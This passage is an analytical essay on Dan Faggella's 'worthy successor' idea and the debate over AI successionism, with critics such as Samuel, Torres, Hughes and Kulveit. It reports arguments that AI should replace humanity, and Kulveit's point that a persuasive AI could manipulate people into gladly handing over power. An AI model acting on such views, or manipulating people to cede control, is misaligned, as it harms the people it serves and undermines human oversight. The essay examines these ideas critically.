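An AI that pursued the growth of intelligence could also do a lot of harm. The goal has no natural stopping point, so Muehlhauser and Bostrom's point about resources applies to it. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, another of Faggella's guests, thinks the real danger of advanced AI is "evolvability", not superintelligence or consciousness. Systems that copy themselves with variations would come under natural selection, which favours whatever spreads, whether or not anyone wanted it. Competition could lead to such selection even if every company started with a well-behaved AI. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, calls a future with one all-powerful AI "monotheism" and contrasts it with "polytheism". Efforts to align the AI matter a great deal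 in the monotheist future, but if many AIs compete, which ones survive would depend partly on how well they compete.

In his list of challenges to global governance, Faggella concedes that an ungoverned race might produce a much more powerful AI that was better able to survive, learn and populate the galaxy. If the development of intelligence were the only measure, the catastrophe he wants to prevent could count as a success. He must therefore have other reasons for preventing it, presumably concern for the people who would die.

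The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that becoming an AI's pet would be no more attractive if the AI were friendly. He thinks that if superintelligence is a real risk, anyone who values human freedom has a strong reason to want AI research stopped. His objection applies to all four targets whenever the AI has the final say. In the electricity case, an AI that respects the vote could still overrule the next one.

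### The reply from moral progress

A good reply in defense of wider values is that people have been badly wrong before. If someone had built an obedient AI in 1750 and aligned it with the preferences of the most powerful people of the day, it would have helped them run the slave trade. Moral concern has widened a great deal since then, and it would be surprising if it had stopped at exactly the right point in our lifetimes.

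Another reason for doubt is that evolution shaped human feelings in ways that helped our ancestors leave descendants, which doesn't make those feelings accurate guides to what is right. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for AI. If they succeed, they count against treating human preferences as final. But they are also awkward for anyone who wants to follow evolution's direction instead, because it would be strange to distrust our values for coming from evolution and then take evolution as a guide.

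The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who have been aligned to serve ants. These humans never develop science, or presumably much else that we value. A superintelligence that served only our present wishes might be a similar waste. Conitzer declines to argue for or against giving AI its freedom, and allows that the analogy may break down. One important difference is that humans, unlike ants, can wonder whether they are asking for the wrong things. The abolition of slavery, for example, came about partly because enslaved people and their allies made others listen.

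The history of moral progress is a strong objection to permanently aligning an AI with what people want today. It is a much weaker objection to aligning it with the values people would hold after reflection, since reflection and argument did much to widen moral concern. It also gives some support to including all sentient beings, because that concern has mostly expanded to cover more of those who can be harmed. It gives little support to treating the growth of intelligence as a goal in itself. Abolitionists did not argue that freeing people would increase the world's intelligence, and their case would have been just as good if it did not.

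## How did these ideas become the worthy successor?

By the spring of 2024, Faggella was using the term "worthy successor" for the mind he wanted the posthuman transition to lead to. The earliest firmly dated use is from 3 May that year, in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He and the host discussed whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all, then spent about a quarter of an hour on what such a successor would be. The phrase is probably older. His main written account, the essay *A Worthy Successor - The Purpose of AGI*, may predate the interview, as may *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an undated conversation with the technology journalist John Koetsier in which Faggella already treats the term as his own.

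### What makes a successor worthy?

Faggella's written definition, quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, describes a worthy successor as "an entity with more capability" and more intelligence than humans. The entity must also be so valuable that one would gladly hand the future to it, so a machine could be more intelligent than every human and still be unworthy. Faggella told Koetsier that he doesn't expect a worthy successor to arrive automatically if developers pour computing power into "the first thing that smells like strong AI".

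The definition doesn't specify who has to be glad. If Faggella would happily hand the world to a machine and his neighbour wouldn't, they need another standard to decide whether it is worthy. In January 2026 he discussed "two traits of a worthy successor" with the journalist Robert Wright (NonZero Newsletter, 2026). The two are most likely sentience and potentia, since he often discusses both elsewhere.

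Faggella takes the word "potentia" from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who used it to mean a thing's power to exist and act. Faggella uses it for the powers by which life survives and develops. Bacteria have a little, because they can find food and divide. Humans have much more, because they can also farm, write and build telescopes. Faggella hopes that potentia will go on "blossoming" into the universe after us. Spinoza thought that joy accompanies an increase in a being's power.

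Sentience and potentia might not occur together in a machine. Unfeeling factories that copied themselves across the galaxy would have enormous potentia but no sentience. A permanently blissful mind that did nothing would have plenty of sentience and hardly any potentia. Neither would qualify if a worthy successor needs both traits, but someone still has to decide how much of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

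### What changed after Sentient Potential

| | Early work, 2013 to 2014 | Later work, from about 2024 | Does he explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries value | Conscious experience | Sentience together with potentia | No, it is an inference |
| Who becomes posthuman | Mostly enhanced people | Mostly machines | Yes |
| What he asks for | Open discussion | Discussion, and a chosen direction for AI | Only in part |

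Faggella's view of what has value changed gradually. In the Springfield talk, he treated conscious awareness as the only thing that matters, and in the governance essay some years later he added the ability to understand and create. By the time he spoke with Koetsier, the best he hoped for was that a great intelligence would copy people's minds into a "sugar cube of compute", where each could live through a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the machine found "something actually productive" to do with the hardware. But if only conscious awareness mattered, a trillion years of bliss would already be about as productive a use of the hardware as possible. He may mean that the machine would use it for even better experiences of its own. More likely, he now thinks that growth and achievement count as well.

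Faggella still makes the older argument, though. He also told Koetsier that humans experience far more richness than the "wiggling amino acids" they came from, and that there is presumably as much richness again above us. This extrapolation is weak. Amino acids presumably feel nothing, so the comparison shows only that experience began at some point, not how much further it can go.

Faggella explains why machines have replaced enhanced people in his thinking. When Koetsier asked whether he would upload himself or have a brain implant, he called merging with AI a "noble and beautiful vision" but doubted that it was realistic. He argued that we don't ask goldfinches how to reroute the sewers, and he couldn't see what his own intelligence would add to a world of planet-sized computers. He still sees a smaller role for implants, because getting closer to the neurons may help researchers learn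 how to build AGI, and perhaps how to make it conscious.

This is a reasonable argument about who will be useful, but it doesn't establish who should have a say. A small child can't help plan a sewer either, but the planners still have to keep the sewage away from her. It is also unclear why enhancement should reach its limit so early. A person enhanced as far as Faggella imagined in 2013 might well keep up with the machines, although so little of the original person might remain that it would hardly matter whether the result came from enhancing a person or building a machine.

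His recommendations have changed the most. In May 2013 he warned against pointing in any one direction as the answer. He now points in one, although he calls his position provisional. He sorts views about the future into a grid with three destinations. Under "preservation", nobody may build anything that goes beyond humanity. Under "progression", people may use implants and powerful AI, but humans stay at the centre. Under "ascension", intelligence rises as far above us as we have risen above fish. Each destination can be reached by strict control, by international collaboration, or with no regulation at all.

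Faggella favours ascension through collaboration and calls ascension "the great moral good", but he would stay at progression for a while to avoid an arms race. He places the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at progression through collaboration, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy near preservation under strict control. In Faggella's account, Yampolskiy thinks posthuman value wouldn't count, however great it was, because it wouldn't be human.

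Faggella still wants a discussion, since he means the grid as a way to ask people why they hold their views. His old argument that no species lasts also gives him a reason to prepare for a successor. But he doesn't explain why he stopped thinking it dangerous to name a destination. Perhaps he came to think AGI was close enough that having no destination was more dangerous, though this is a guess.

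### The Trajectory and the symposia

On his podcast *The Trajectory*, Faggella continues the method of Sentient Potential with the narrower question of what should come after humanity, and how to define and create a worthy successor. He announced his conversation with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, as the sixth and final part of a "Worthy Successor" series. The series continued, however, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in the eighth part, *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, and the philosopher Peter Singer in the tenth.

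The titles suggest that the guests want quite different things. Singer's episode, *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, is close to the early premise about experience, while a mind that plays the longest games sounds more like potentia. The title of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's episode, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, does not suggest that humanity should step aside. The notes to *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*, with the researcher Anders Sandberg, describe the series as a way to sort preferable futures from non-preferable ones, which is a more open aim than the name "Worthy Successor" implies.

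In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" at a mansion in San Francisco. He said that AI founders and researchers attended, according to *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press. One speaker at the symposium used the phrase "cosmic alignment".

A second symposium followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson a brave man and said most people in the room disagreed with him.

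Faggella's own talk in New York was about the "flame of consciousness", which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He argued that humanity carries the flame for now but may not be its best carrier. He suggested that we should let AI carry it if AI could take it much further and create kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine.

The premise is recognisably that of the Springfield talk, but the conclusion is new. One torch can light another without going out, so the metaphor supports making conscious machines much better than it supports replacing people. To justify replacement, Faggella needs the further claim that people and machines can't share resources or power. The argument also depends on the machines being conscious. At drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs learn from human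 text, so the human spirit would live on in them. By Faggella's standard that isn't enough, because a library also preserves human text but isn't conscious.

Both gatherings are somewhat at odds with Faggella's old hope for a global conversation. The New York gathering was by invitation only, and Samuel could quote only the keynote speakers by name. But anyone can listen to the podcast, and Faggella gave a keynote slot to a man who rejected the whole idea of a worthy successor.

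### Is replacement different from enhancement?

Samuel calls the people at the New York meeting "AI successionists", meaning people who think AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Vox traces the rise of this view among technologists to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. The article also covers effective accelerationism, a movement that wants advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity. Faggella shares some of the movement's hopes for the distant future but rejects its haste.

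Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label is misleading because many influential people reject separate machine successors but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, for example, has said that people must merge with machines to survive. Torres describes the programme as having two steps: creating or becoming posthumans, and then letting them replace everyone else. Someone can accept the first step and hope for coexistence, but Torres finds that hope implausible because posthumans would have little reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources.

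Unlike most of the recent criticism, this argument applies directly to the early work, where Faggella was interested in the first step and didn't discuss the second. His later career fits the pattern, since he now expects humanity to give way to its successors. But one person's change of mind is weak evidence about posthumans. The argument also assumes that powerful beings keep only what they can use, but people look after elderly relatives and pay for nature reserves. Torres could fairly answer that people have also wiped out many species, so goodwill alone wouldn't be enough to protect coexistence.

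James Hughes, a transhumanist writing for IEET, where Faggella is a Fellow, separates enhancement from machine succession much more sharply in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). In 2010 the bioethicist Nick Agar named Hughes as one of four targets in a book against radical enhancement. Agar argued that our values are rooted in what we are, and that beings far beyond our comprehension would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well. Hughes still thinks this is a weak argument against gradual, democratic enhancement, because a woman with an implant for dementia remains somebody's daughter and continues to vote and pay taxes. But he now finds it a strong argument against machine minds that arrive all at once and that even their makers don't understand. He wants a "conservative immigration policy" under which machines gain legal status as they earn trust.

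Hughes's distinction counts against the later work but not against most of the early work, although the trillions of minds inside computers that Faggella imagined in 2013 would be immigrants too. Enhancement may also be less gentle than Hughes hopes. If workers took Faggella's sleep pill to keep up with their competitors, for example, the change could happen too fast for any democracy to manage. Hughes would probably agree that unequal power is dangerous, since he describes today's billionaires as the hostile posthumans we already have.

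### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point". As she puts it, "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who would trade people for intelligence or complexity in the abstract, and it counts against potentia without sentience. It is weaker against a conscious successor, which would also be someone and could be just as valuable to itself. It also doesn't challenge the Springfield premise, which already tied value to beings with experiences.

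She doesn't want to freeze humanity as it is, either. She accepts that people won't look the same in a million years, and she thinks allowing technology only as a remedy for disease is insufficient, because humans have been altering themselves since farming changed their jaws. She calls for a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse. Faggella asked nearly the same question in August 2013, so her proposal in a way continues his earlier question, though it rivals his later answer. On the podcast The Gray Area, she also discussed how successionism borrows from religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. The trillion years of bliss are an obvious example, and Koetsier compared them to a simulated heaven. The resemblance is a reason to check for wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

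The writer David Shapiro, who says he once believed that machines would succeed us, asks by what standard humanity is unworthy. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro reads potentia as "the spark of life" and finds Faggella's outlook misanthropic. He accepts that machines will surpass people in practically every ability, but denies that they must therefore take over. He argues that nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity, and that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human form instead of leaving it behind.

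"The spark of life" misses the important point that potentia comes in degrees, whereas a thing either has a spark or lacks one. The charge of misanthropy is also too quick, since a teacher can hope that her students will surpass her without despising herself. Shapiro's question about the standard is much better, because Faggella has never said how much potentia or sentience would make a machine worthy. That question also applies to the early work, which left "beneficial" undefined. The misanthropy charge doesn't, because the implants of 2013 were meant to give people more of what they already loved.

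One reader on the forum LessWrong thinks that critics have misread Faggella. This reader agrees that many proposed measures of value break down at the extreme (random noise, for instance, is extremely complex) but doesn't think potentia is one of them. The reader takes potentia to mean life growing more complex while respecting individual people, and sees the podcast as a place to question whether humans must be in charge, without assuming that AIs will replace them. This view of the podcast fits its variety of guests, but the definition of potentia is hard to reconcile with what Faggella told Koetsier, where the most that individual people could expect was "a bit of charity".

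### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) explains why people adopt successionism without relying on whether it is true. Kulveit argues that people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic are uncomfortable, because they want to be the heroes of their own story and find the prospect of becoming obsolete sad. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes this tension, so the belief spreads. Kulveit quotes Faggella twice, once from a post saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, as an example of how such ideas make the loss of humanity seem less bad.

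That post gives Shapiro's charge of misanthropy some support. But the explanation doesn't fit Faggella well, though it may better explain the loud applause in New York. He was writing about posthuman minds in 2013, he studies the AI market instead of building models, and he dismisses the comforting idea that people will merge with the machines as a childlike belief in their own specialness.

A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. Faggella did something similar when he told Koetsier that most business leaders ignore the posthuman future because they want to believe their children will still be enjoying the family lake house in twenty years. If discomfort can lead people either to accept succession or to refuse to think about it, pointing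 to discomfort doesn't show who is right.

Kulveit's direct arguments, which he gives in an appendix, are more useful. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some handover might someday be good, then move to the claim that whatever handover is coming will be good. Faggella avoids this mistake when he says that a worthy successor won't come automatically. Another is that an AI can get better at persuasion without getting better at moral philosophy. Some people have already given money and devotion to chatbot personas. A manipulative machine could make us glad to hand over power, which is a serious problem for a definition that depends on our being glad to do so.

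Kulveit also argues that people could become much wiser, individually and together, and should improve themselves before they consider any handover. This is an objection only to Faggella's later work, since he was asking for something similar in 2013. Another commenter replies that humans improve far too slowly to keep pace with AI, which is roughly why Faggella stopped expecting enhanced people to lead. If that is right, it is as much a reason to slow AI down as to accept a successor. Faggella's wish to wait at "progression" for a while suggests that he partly agrees.
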